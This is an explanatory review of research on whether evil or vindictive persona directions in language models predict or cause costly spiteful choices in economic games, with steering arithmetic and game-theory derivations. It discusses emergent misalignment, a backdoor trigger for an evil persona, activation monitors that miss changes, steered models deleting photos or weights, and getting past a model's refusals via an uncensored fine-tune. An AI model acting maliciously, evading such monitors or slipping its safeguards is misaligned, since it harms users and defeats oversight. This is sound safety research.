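# Testing malicious persona directions in language models against spiteful choices in economic games

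## What is being tested and why it matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, turn text into long lists of numbers and use them to compute the next word. Researchers have found patterns in those numbers that go with evil, cruel or vindictive writing, and they can strengthen or weaken the patterns while a model writes. Whether the same patterns are involved in decisions to hurt someone is a separate question. A model that writes a cruel threat gives up nothing by doing so, and may only be imitating villains in its training text. In an economic game, by contrast, a model with 100 points might give up 10 of them to make a stranger lose 50, even though it gets nothing in return.

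Researchers already give language models the option to harm another player at this rate. In one game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the model learns that its partner kept 50 points after the model had given 50 away. The model may then remove 30 points from the partner, giving up 1 of its own for every 5 removed. Unlike the stranger in the first example, this partner has done something to provoke the model.

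### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in successive stages called layers. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To find a malicious direction, researchers commonly take the average activation over malicious answers and subtract the average over harmless ones. When the two sets of answers come from contrasting prompts, the result is called a persona vector, a name that comes from work Chen and colleagues published in 2025.

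Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the malicious direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the model computes the activation a = (2, 1). The projection of a onto v, which measures how far a lies along the arrow, is their dot product:

a · v = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.0

A token in a cruel passage might give the activation (3, 4), with a projection of 5.0. Steering means adding a multiple k of the direction to the activations while the model writes. With k = 3,

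(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

and the projection rises to 5.0. With k = −3 the activation becomes (0.2, −1.4) and the projection falls to −1.0.

The steered activation now has the same projection as the one from the cruel passage, but (3.8, 3.4) and (3, 4) are different points. A projection keeps only one coordinate. Steering changes only that coordinate at that layer, so the steered model's state may differ from the one it would have reached if it had become cruel without steering.

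The size of k means little unless we know how the vector is scaled. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, add multiples of the raw vector, while Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set the step as a fraction of the usual length of an activation in the model they steer. A coefficient of 3 in the first scheme therefore can't be compared directly with a coefficient in the second. Too large a push also damages the text. At extreme strengths, Sun and Zhang saw stated reasons that did not match the final choice and occasional switches between English and Chinese.

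Researchers usually check whether steering has worked by asking another language model for a trait score, which rates from 0 to 100 how strongly the output shows the trait. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), the rubric for evil has this judge look for an active effort to harm, manipulate or torment people out of malice. The judge receives a question and an answer, neither of which has to involve giving anything up.

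### Spite, selfishness and punishment

"Evil" is a broad term in this research. Moskvoretskii and colleagues illustrate it with a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, to which the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. That answer is nasty, but it is also profitable. Someone who follows it wants the money, and the neighbour's loss is a by-product.

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate the preferences of others. "Intrinsically" means that the agent values the other's loss for its own sake, not for anything the loss brings. Because the motivation need only exist under some conditions, the definition includes agents that are spiteful only toward particular targets. Generalised spite is aimed at others regardless of who they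 are or what they have done, and Macé and colleagues consider an unconditional desire to impose large losses rare in humans. Vengefulness is aimed at those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a norm, and they consider the desire to punish wrongdoing ubiquitous among humans. Group-specific spite is aimed at members of some group, whatever the individual has done.

Neither a selfish agent nor a callous one would give up 10 points to destroy 50 of a stranger's. A selfish agent cares about its own payoff and harms others when it gains by doing so. A callous agent gives no weight to others' losses, so it will not give up points to cause or prevent them.

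Punishment is harder to separate, because an agent may give up those 10 points in the hope that the other player behaves better next time. Macé and colleagues distinguish this kind of punishment from vengefulness and want AI systems to remain capable of it. The two can be told apart when the players won't meet again and no one else can learn from the example. Even then, people often accept a loss to punish someone. A review of revenge research that Macé and colleagues quote cites economic games in which players retaliated against partners they knew they would not meet again. Such spite, which is aimed at supposed wrongdoers and goes beyond what deterrence would justify, is usually called vindictiveness.

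In *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor defines a preference without relying on any view about inner life. A system prefers a consequence if it chooses actions that it believes will make that consequence more likely, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. By that standard, a single payment of 10 points is only one observation, and spite would be a pattern of such payments that persists when the wording, stakes and opponent change.

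### The two claims

The predictive claim is that a model whose activations project further onto a malicious direction will do more harm to others at a cost to itself. To test this without steering the model, a researcher measures the projection before the model chooses and checks whether higher projections go with a greater willingness to pay to harm others. The causal claim is that steering along the direction increases such harm and steering against it reduces it.

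A model's projection onto the malicious persona direction could predict harmful choices even if steering along that direction didn't change them. For example, an insulting opponent might raise the projection and separately provoke retaliation. Strong enough steering might also make a model choose harmfully even if its ordinary variation along the direction is unrelated to its choices.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) describe an experiment in which a model's ratings differed from readings of its activations. They had Gemma 4 12B, an open model, rate the motives of a physician who reports a colleague's fraudulent billing. At the same point in the prompt, they read each motive from the activations with a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples. They put the ratings and readings on a common scale, where 0 is the level of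 texts that state the opposite of the motive and 1 is the level of texts that state the motive outright. Adding a sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a post raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50 and the internal reading by 0.03. The uncertainty on the second figure is wide, but a monitor using that direction could have missed most of the change.

Wu and Shi measured self-interest and intent to harm with separate probes, but shifting the model's activations along one malevolent direction raised its ratings of both to the human level. Steering meant to add malice may therefore add self-interest too. In these tests, the model was rating a third person's motives, with no payoff of its own at stake.

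### Why cruel text settles neither claim

Experiments on text support both claims. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a hidden trigger that switches on an evil persona. The projection onto the evil vector and the trait score both stayed near baseline without the trigger and rose with it. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues added evil vectors to the activations of OLMo-3, another open model, its answers scored as more evil.

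A model loses nothing by writing a villain's lines, so its trait score cannot distinguish a model that would accept a loss to do harm from one that would not. The method also favours high scores, because researchers commonly build the direction only from answers that a judge has rated as showing the trait, then have the same judge, or a similar one, rate the steered output. A high score confirms that the direction reproduces what the judge rates as evil. Sun and Zhang, who used one model both to rate traits and to assess the games, acknowledge this potential circularity.

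Making the model pay to do harm could even reverse the effect of steering. If an evil vector encodes greed as well as cruelty, steering along it would push the model both to keep its 10 points and to destroy the stranger's 50, and the trait score doesn't show which push is stronger. The steered model might write worse things but pay to harm others less often. There is some evidence that steering can change some antisocial traits without changing others. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), steering towards the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) raised a model's scores for exploitation and aggression on a questionnaire but did not change its answers to either item on deception.

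Steering has also moved a model's words and choices in opposite directions in a game. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B towards forgiveness and had it play a trust game with a partner who had already betrayed it. The judge rated the steered model's text as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving because it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent small, cautious sums.

Even so, results on text are worth considering. The same researchers steered the model towards altruism and raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55 in a dictator game, where one player decides how to divide $100. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), which alters a model's attention weights instead of adding a fixed vector, found that stronger steering of text went with stronger steering in interactive tasks, including two bargaining games. Success on text makes the two claims worth testing,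 but it is not enough to predict even whether a malicious direction will make a costly choice more or less likely.

### What depends on the answer

The Center on Long-Term Risk researches s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring dangerous dispositions towards understanding and steering how they arise, with more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The reasoning is that an AI system that escapes human control would be less bad if it were indifferent to people than if it wished them harm, because a powerful malicious system could produce outcomes significantly worse than the destruction of everything of value.

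Macé and colleagues also argue that spite could make AI systems more likely to fight each other. Suppose a fight would destroy 10 units of each side's resources. A selfish agent counts that as a loss of 10. A spiteful agent that values each unit its rival loses at half a unit gained for itself counts it as a loss of 5, so it will fight in some cases where the selfish agent would settle. Training might produce spiteful agents in several ways, for example by rewarding whichever agent finishes ahead of the others, or by having a model imitate people who retaliate when it does them no good. Agents tend to protect their existing preferences, so spite acquired early could last.

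The organisation's own researchers say that none of this is certain. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) acknowledge that strong optimisation might produce the same dispositions whatever persona a model starts with, and that very advanced systems might have personas too alien to fit human categories. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system. They also consider whether rivals would offer a less spiteful AI worse terms, and expect this effect to be small.

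If malicious directions do govern costly harm, developers could monitor a running system by tracking its projection onto the direction, and could suppress the trait by steering with a negative k. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both uses for persona vectors in general. Both depend on the claims under test. If the predictive claim fails, a monitor may flag crime fiction and miss a courteous agent that pays to ruin a competitor. If the causal claim fails, the result could be worse, because steering against the direction might make the model's language less hostile without changing its choices, and developers would lose a warning sign.

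Taylor asks that measurements at least predict behaviour across the contexts researchers can check, since nobody can stage a real conflict between powerful AI systems to validate them. A game in which players must pay to harm others is one such context, and it is cheap to run.

No published study appears to have measured or steered a model's activations along a malicious direction and then recorded how much of its own payoff the model gave up to harm another player. The closest experiment on harmful choices is in *The Pain Axis*, where Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 models along a direction for pain and offered them buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own. The steered models chose these buttons in 51 to 94% of trials, compared with 0 to 5% without steering. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this mostly as a breakdown of the models'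 usual avoidance of harm. Since steering along a pain direction can also increase harmful choices, an increase under a malicious direction would not by itself show that malice was the cause.

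## How a malicious direction is found and how well it predicts malicious text

Most malicious directions in this research come from a procedure that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. A researcher names a trait and describes it in ordinary language, and an automated pipeline produces the vector. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), but in principle the same steps work for any trait that someone can define, including vindictiveness. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Persona vectors* (2025), covers tests on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

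### From a description to a vector

The pipeline turns the description of evil as harm done out of malice into pairs of system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the user's question. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be evil and the other tells it to be harmless. The questions are ordinary, such as how to get ahead quickly in a career. Later studies that follow the procedure use five pairs of prompts and ask the same 20 questions under each prompt, so the model gives 100 answers under evil prompts and 100 under harmless ones.

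A judge then gives every answer a trait score. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* gives the formula, which uses the probability p(s) that the judge assigns to each whole number s from 0 to 100:

trait score = Σ s·p(s) / Σ p(s)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to 80, 0.3 to 90 and 0.1 to declining to score, the trait score is (0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.9, or about 83. Researchers discard the answer if the total probability on numbers is less than 0.25.

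Some answers have to go before the averaging starts. A model told to be evil may refuse, or produce nonsense, and averaging those answers in would blur the direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues keep only answers that score above 50 both for showing the intended persona and for coherence. For each remaining answer x, they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer, which gives h(x). The persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

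v = mean of h(x) over evil answers − mean of h(x) over harmless answers

If the evil answers average (3, 5) and the harmless ones (0, 1), then v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the direction used in the earlier example.

The vector is computed from averages over the tokens of the answers, so it describes a model while it is writing something evil. It captures whatever differs between the two sets of answers, including vocabulary and tone. The procedure does not involve decisions, and a model playing a game may make its choice before it writes anything.

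The calculation gives a different vector at each layer. Researchers usually steer at several layers and choose the one where the trait score rises most. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, did this for 53 traits in two open models and found that the best layer was most often 20 in Qwen3-8B and 15 in gpt-oss-20b. A layer chosen this way is the best one for changing text, but it may not be the best one for changing choices.

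### Predicting evil text from the prompt

To use the vector as a monitor, Chen and colleagues measured the projection before the model began its answer. They combined different questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. According to Anthropic, the evil projection was higher when the model went on to give an evil answer, which supports the claim that the projection predicts malicious text.

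The support is weaker than it looks because the prompts differ so much. Suppose a researcher asks four questions under a prompt that forbids evil and four under a prompt that demands it. Under the forbidding prompt, the projections are 1, 2, 1 and 2 and the trait scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10. Under the demanding prompt, the projections are 5, 6, 5 and 6 and the scores are 80, 80, 90 and 90. The correlation between projection and score is 0.96 over all eight answers but zero within either prompt. In this invented case, the researcher could use the projection only to tell which prompt the model received, which they already knew.

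Using prompts that range from discouraging to encouraging makes this pattern likely, so the correlation could be high across all prompts but much lower among answers to a single type of prompt. The hidden-trigger experiment in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* has the same limitation, because it compares a model that has seen the trigger with one that hasn't.

A player in an economic game usually keeps the same instructions for the whole session. The projection is therefore useful there only if it separates rounds in which the player pays to do harm from rounds in which it doesn't, under the same prompt. This makes the correlation within one type of prompt the fair benchmark from text. Comparing a correlation from games with the pooled correlation would make the direction look worse at predicting choices than it is.

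### Predicting the effects of further training

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's character in ways its developers didn't intend. One such change is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated matters. Chen and colleagues found that even training on wrong answers to school mathematics problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

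These cases provide a different test of the vector. Researchers give the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and measure how far its average activation has moved:

shift = (mean activation after − mean activation before) · v / |v|

Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. The system prompt can't explain that result, because the change comes from the training data. But each data point is a whole fine-tuned model, so the result shows that the vector can rank models, not that it can predict which of one model's answers will be cruel.

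Researchers can use the same arithmetic to screen data before training on it. They take the average activation over the answers in a dataset, subtract the average over the model's own answers to the same questions, and project the difference onto the vector to get a score. Anthropic reports that this score predicted which datasets would induce which traits. Training on the highest-scoring samples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations made a model express the trait more than training on random samples did. The effect held even after another language model had filtered out samples that openly showed the trait, so the scores identified trait-inducing samples that the filter had missed.

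Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a case where the screening fails. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on two datasets containing false versions of 12 recent news facts. One dataset came from instructions to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the falsehood was true. Training on the first dataset produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two datasets had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, including evil, so the projections did not predict which would cause more misalignment. The vectors did separate false data from true data, mainly through hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness.

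Villegas-Suarez and colleagues counted misaligned answers of every kind, while Chen and colleagues scored particular traits, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Both fit a pattern in which projections capture large, obvious contrasts well and finer ones poorly. In the same study, training on increasingly wrong mathematics raised the share of misaligned answers from 4% to over 60%. The models moved furthest along the persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, so monitoring only the evil vector would have shown less of the change.

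### Steering along and against the vector

When Chen and colleagues added the evil vector, the models began to talk about unethical acts. Subtracting it from a model that had become evil through fine-tuning reversed much of the change but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a common test of knowledge and reasoning. So if steering with a negative k makes a model destroy less of another player's money in a game, this may be because the model no longer understands the rules and payoffs.

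Chen and colleagues had more success with a method they compare to a vaccine. They added the evil vector while fine-tuning on harmful data and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the evil needed to fit the data, training built less of it into the model. MMLU scores hardly fell. In a preliminary check using correct medical advice as training data, the model scored 72.4 on MMLU before fine-tuning, 72.3 after fine-tuning with the vector, and 68.8 after fine-tuning without it.

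Steering a model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning can make it more misaligned. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this steering raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Removing the persona's component from the activations reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

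Removal differs from steering with a negative k. To remove a direction of length 1, researchers subtract exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

a − (a · v)v

The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing the direction gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero, whereas steering with k = −3 lowers the projection to −1. If an activation's projection starts near zero, removal barely changes the activation, but steering with k = −3 pushes the projection to about −3, which may be further than the model ever goes without steering. "Steering against malice" could refer to either operation, so a report of a test on choices has to specify which one the test used.

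Published effects on trait scores vary with the model and the type of text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the base version of OLMo-3, which hadn't yet been trained to be an assistant. Without steering, it scored between 1 and 2 out of 100 for evil. The vector added 11 points when the model continued a character description, 22 for a dialogue and 7 for a story. The standard deviations were between 23 and 31 points, which suggests that steering changed some answers a lot and many very little. A separate check found that the persona vectors had three to ten times the effect of random vectors of the same strength, so the increase isn't just an effect of disturbing the model.

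Stronger steering can weaken a trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. As the coefficient increased, trait scores typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate value and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and 80 for answers from models that were only told how to behave. A fall in harmful choices at high coefficients could therefore occur just because the model has stopped answering the question.

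### Many vectors that all produce evil text

Evil directions form early in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working evil direction from OLMo-3 after roughly 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of its pretraining run of about 6 trillion. The direction may form even earlier, but the method can't extract it until the model can write coherent evil text. Directions extracted at these early stages also steered the finished assistant. Later training had made the assistant harder to push towards evil, mostly in the stage where it learns from people's preferences between answers, but hadn't removed the direction. A polite chatbot may therefore still have an evil direction that researchers can extract and test.

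The result held only in part for Apertus-8B, a model with a different training recipe. Its evil vectors steered the base model from the earliest available point in training, but vectors from before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

Different vectors can also produce similar scores. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine, which is their dot product after both are scaled to length 1. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The earliest evil vectors in OLMo-3 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final one but still made text more evil. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. Each pair had a cosine below 0.5, but every vector raised evil scores on all three kinds of text.

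A trait score doesn't identify a single evil direction. Two researchers could each extract a vector, confirm that it produces evil text, and then get different results in a money-burning game because the parts their vectors don't share affect choices differently. A negative result would count only against the vector tested, so a convincing test needs several vectors built from different kinds of text.

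The choice of judge matters less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the extraction with a judge from another company and got nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93. In *PERSONA* (2026), personality scores from three judges, each from a different organisation, all rose steadily as steering increased. Human raters agreed with the judge about evil in 57 of 60 comparisons, but these were easy cases in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores are peculiar to one judge.

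### When the procedure fails

In some models, the standard procedure can't produce an evil vector. Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits into natural ones, which a model shows without help, steerable ones, which steering brings out, and intractable ones, for which the method gives no usable signal. Qwen3-8B had no intractable traits among the 19 general ones, which included evil. But gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers whenever the word "evil" appeared in its system prompt, so there were no evil answers to average.

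Zeng and colleagues got around the refusals by extracting the vector from an already published version of gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned to ignore ethical limits. This version's answers scored 56 for evil under the evil prompts and 4 under the opposite ones. When they added the resulting vector to the original model, its evil score reached 62 at the best layer, with a standard deviation of 44 points because the model still refused some of the time. The refusals appeared in its written reasoning, where it identified that it was moving towards harmful content and changed course.

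The study has no comparison with random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers. Even so, the refusals suggest that in games, a reasoning model may detect that it is about to hurt another player and correct itself before choosing. The choice would then reflect the strength of its safety training more than the effect of the vector.

Two studies disagree on whether a vector is more likely to work when its positive and negative examples lie far apart. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and the average trait score across their 50 behaviours. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong correlation (0.76) between their measure of separation and how well steering worked across six models and 38 datasets.

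The two studies measured different things. Bhattarai and Alhanai divide the squared distance between the two group means by the spread within the groups:

separation = |v|² / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

If the means are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 4 / 2 = 2. If each group has a variance of 4, the separation falls to 4 / 8 = 0.5, because the groups overlap more. The raw distance is 2 in both cases. Bas and Novak worked at a single layer and used a raw difference, which they describe in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores. Their result is a good reason to distrust raw distances, but it doesn't rule out the adjusted measure.

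Bhattarai and Alhanai also measured a different outcome. They gave models questions with two possible answers and measured how quickly the preference for one answer grew as steering increased. Choosing between two answers is closer to a decision in a game than writing an essay is, although the model gives up nothing by choosing either one. Their measure would be a sensible check on a malicious vector before anyone uses it in games.

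In the 50-behaviour study, steering Llama towards misaligned behaviours as a group raised trait scores slightly more than prompting did, to 71 compared with 69. But steering did worse than prompting for psychopathy, the behaviour in the study most directly related to malice. Although this is one trait in one small model, it shows that a vector for a malicious trait may not work even when vectors for deception or hunger for power do.

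### What the evil vector contains

An evil vector combines several traits. Chen and colleagues split theirs with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into many mostly interpretable components, and found components for insults and for sadistic cruelty. A model pushed along such a vector becomes both ruder and crueller, but only cruelty is obviously connected to paying to hurt someone. In OLMo-3, the vectors for evil and impoliteness also moved in parallel during pretraining, which led Moskvoretskii and colleagues to suggest that the two traits are intertwined.

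They also sorted evil texts by motive, using four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: instrumental evil (harm as a means to something else), sadism (harm for pleasure), threatened egotism (attacks on people who have challenged the attacker), and idealism (harm that the attacker considers morally justified).

Instrumental evil was the most common category in the text OLMo-3 produced under every version of the vector. The description specifies harm out of malice, but the model mostly represents an evil character as someone who hurts people to get what he wants. This complicates a test of spite, because greed may offset cruelty when harming someone costs money.

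The other motives depended on the type of text used to extract the vector. In OLMo-3, vectors from character descriptions produced more threatened egotism, while vectors from dialogues produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, dialogue vectors produced a good deal of sadism. A researcher can't infer the motives from the type of text alone and has to check them in each model.

### A separate direction for vindictiveness

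Threatened egotism and idealism are the closest of Baumeister's categories to vindictiveness, and both were rare in the texts that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used to build their standard evil vector. Even the prompts that mention revenge don't reliably produce vindictive text. When the steered model was asked to continue a sentence about a man taking revenge on someone who had hurt him deeply, it described a man who tortures and murders for fun. The judge scored this continuation 95 for evil, but the original injury plays no part in it.

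Adding an evil vector to an anger vector is unlikely to produce vindictiveness, because Zeng and colleagues found that vectors often interfere with each other. Of 120 pairs of steerable traits, 40 lost more than 20 points on both traits when the two vectors were added. Steering against a forgiveness vector, such as the one Sun and Zhang used, isn't equivalent to steering toward vindictiveness, since a player can withhold forgiveness without paying to hurt anyone.

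A new vector needs its own contrast data, and the negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If researchers compare vengeful answers with kind ones, the difference will contain hostility, rudeness and anger as well as revenge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls two features entangled when their directions aren't at right angles, so that steering along one also moves the other. For example, it describes models that refused fewer harmful requests after researchers steered them towards positive sentiment.

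Four groups of answers would separate revenge from general hostility better than two. In half the scenarios, someone has wronged the character, and in the other half the same person has done nothing. In each half, some answers harm the person and some leave them alone. Writing m for the mean activation in a group, the vector is

v = (m[wronged, harms] − m[wronged, refrains]) − (m[not wronged, harms] − m[not wronged, refrains])

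The first bracket contains general hostility plus whatever is special about hurting a wrongdoer, and the second contains only general hostility. Suppose the activations have three coordinates, for hostility, anger at the wrong and vindictiveness. The group means might be (4, 3, 2) and (1, 3, 0) when the character has been wronged, and (4, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) when he hasn't. The brackets are then (3, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0), and subtracting the second from the first leaves (0, 0, 2). Real activations won't divide this neatly, but the design removes the most obvious confounds, general hostility and anger at the wrong.

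The scenarios also have to rule out other reasons for revenge. The character should pay to do the harm and gain nothing from it, in a single encounter that no one else learns about. Answers in which the character refrains from revenge should express as much anger as those in which the character takes it. Otherwise the vector will pick up anger from the first bracket. The prompts should describe the behaviour without the word "evil", because that word alone may make a model refuse.

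A vector computed from four group means is noisier than one computed from two. With equal groups, the variance of the error doubles, so each group needs twice as many answers for the same precision, and the whole design needs four times as many. Filtering further increases the number of answers that must be generated. In OLMo-3, 72% of the answer pairs based on character descriptions passed the filter for evil, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. At the rate for dialogues, keeping 100 pairs takes about 700 attempts, and a rubric for vindictiveness would be stricter than one for evil.

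That rubric would need checking by hand. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge's labels for motive with human ones, the sample contained only two cases of threatened egotism. The judge identified both, but it also wrongly applied the label to another text. Two cases are too few to establish that a language model can recognise revenge, let alone tell excessive revenge from a proportionate response.

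The next step would be to compare the finished vector with the evil vector from the same model and layer. A cosine close to 1 would suggest that the model represents revenge as ordinary malice strengthened by provocation, so a separate direction would add little. A low cosine would be more interesting but wouldn't be enough to show that the two traits are distinct, since evil vectors from different kinds of text already have cosines below 0.5 with each other. A difference in behaviour on new questions would be stronger evidence. Steering along the vindictiveness vector should produce harm to people who have wronged the character but not to bystanders, while steering along the evil vector should put both at risk.

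## Games that separate spite from self-interest, envy and fear

Economists have many games for measuring how much people care about a stranger's money, but they designed most of them to detect generosity. The best known, the dictator game, can't detect spite.

Suppose the dictator has 100 to divide and values an outcome as own payoff + w × the other's payoff. A selfish dictator has w = 0, a kind one has a positive w and a spiteful one has a negative w. Giving away x is worth

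(100 − x) + wx = 100 − (1 − w)x

which falls as x rises whenever w is below 1. A dictator with w = 0 therefore gives nothing, and so do dictators with w = −0.5 and w = 0.5. If steering along an evil vector reduced a model's gifts to zero, the model might have become greedy, callous or spiteful, and no lower gift exists that would tell these apart.

Changing the price of giving helps measure w, but only for kind players. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a 2002 experiment in which Andreoni and Miller varied the cost of giving from 0.25 to 3. If that cost is what the dictator gives up for each unit the other player receives, a dictator with w = 0.4 gives at 0.25 but not at 0.5, which places w between those two numbers. Dictators with w at or below zero give at none of these prices.

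When the sum is fixed, giving also narrows the gap between the players, so a gift may come from concern for the other player or from a dislike of inequality, as Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. Some gifts may come from neither. According to *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021), some people who give in a dictator game would rather avoid the game and keep the money, and they give only when faced with the choice. Similarly, a player may destroy money just because the experiment offers the option.

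### Paying to destroy

A test for spite must let a player pay to make the other player worse off. If harm is free, a callous player has no reason to avoid it and may choose it by chance. In a typical example from Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, two players have $10 each, and each may pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money.

Multiplied by ten, this is the earlier choice of giving up 10 to destroy 50 of a stranger's, with both players holding 100. The price of harm is 10/50, or 0.2. A player who leaves the money alone gets 100 + 100w, and a player who burns gets 90 + 50w. Burning is better only if

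90 + 50w > 100 + 100w, which means w < −0.2

A purely selfish player (w = 0) never burns. A slightly spiteful player (w = −0.1) doesn't either, because it values the harm at only 5.

Envy can also make people burn. In the model of inequality aversion that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, players dislike gaps in either direction:

utility = own − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead)

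Here α measures envy and β measures guilt, and only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. If both players start with 100, burning leaves the player with 90 and the other with 50, which is worth 90 − 40β to the player. That is less than 100 unless β is negative, so nobody who dislikes inequality burns. But if the other player starts with 200, leaving the money alone is worth 100 − 100α and burning is worth 90 − 60α, so anyone with α above 0.25 burns.

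The table below shows how much utility several kinds of player gain or lose by burning.

| Player | Both hold 100 | Other holds 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish or callous (w = 0) | −10 | −10 |
| Kind (w = 0.3) | −25 | −25 |
| Spiteful (w = −0.3) | +5 | +5 |
| Inequality-averse (α = 0.3, β = 0.1) | −14 | +2 |
| Competitive (values each point of lead at 0.5) | +10 | +10 |

Equal endowments separate the spiteful player from the envious one, but not from the competitive one. A competitive player wants to increase its lead, so its utility is own + 0.5 × (own − other), or 1.5 × own − 0.5 × other. This is 1.5 times the utility of a spiteful player with w = −1/3, so no set of payoffs can separate the two in a linear model, as Stanley and colleagues also show algebraically. A player that cares only about finishing first is easier to identify. If it already has 200 and the other player has 100, it has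 no reason to burn, while a spiteful player still does.

Some players may also enjoy the act of destruction and care little about the damage. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) includes both this enjoyment and the desire to cause damage in its model of destructive choices, along with money, relative standing and retaliation. A researcher can separate the first two motives by fixing the cost at 10 and varying the damage. A player with w = −0.3 gains 3 from destroying 10, 15 from destroying 50 and 27 from destroying 90, so it pays only for the two larger amounts. A player that just enjoys pressing the button pays for all three or for none. Only the player with w = −0.3 fits the earlier definition of spite.

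A single choice gives only a bound on w. Letting the player destroy the same amount, 50, at several prices narrows the range. A player who pays 10 but refuses to pay 15 has a w between −0.3 and −0.2. A player who refuses to pay even 5 has a w above −0.1, and could be selfish, kind or slightly spiteful.

Varying the price also helps to separate spite from mistakes. Stanley and colleagues use a standard formula for imperfect choosers, in which the probability of burning depends on the utility gained by it, Δ, and on a noise level, τ:

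P(burn) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

With τ = 5 and equal endowments, the spiteful player in the table (Δ = 5) burns 73% of the time and the selfish player (Δ = −10) burns 12% of the time, so a 12% burning rate at a single price is weak evidence of spite. If the price of destroying the same 50 falls to 2, the selfish player's rate rises to 40%, and it reaches 50% only when burning is free. The spiteful player's rate reaches 50% at a price of 15. The price at which a player burns half the time gives an estimate of −w that doesn't depend on how noisy the player is.

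### Envy and judgements of desert

The original money-burning game, which Zizzo and Oswald introduced in 2001, isn't designed to isolate spite. Participants earned money, and some then received an undeserved gift. Participants could then pay to destroy other people's earnings, and many did. According to Jeon and Mago, participants who had unfairly fallen behind because of the gifts were more likely to burn others' money, and the price of burning made little difference.

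That indifference to price is hard to reconcile with any fixed w, because a player with w = −0.3 should stop burning once the price goes above 0.3. Players may also have burned money out of envy, anger at the unfair gifts, or fear that others would burn theirs. In 2003, Zizzo removed the fear motive by letting only one player burn. People then burned less and responded more to the price, but they still burned in ways that reduced inequality.

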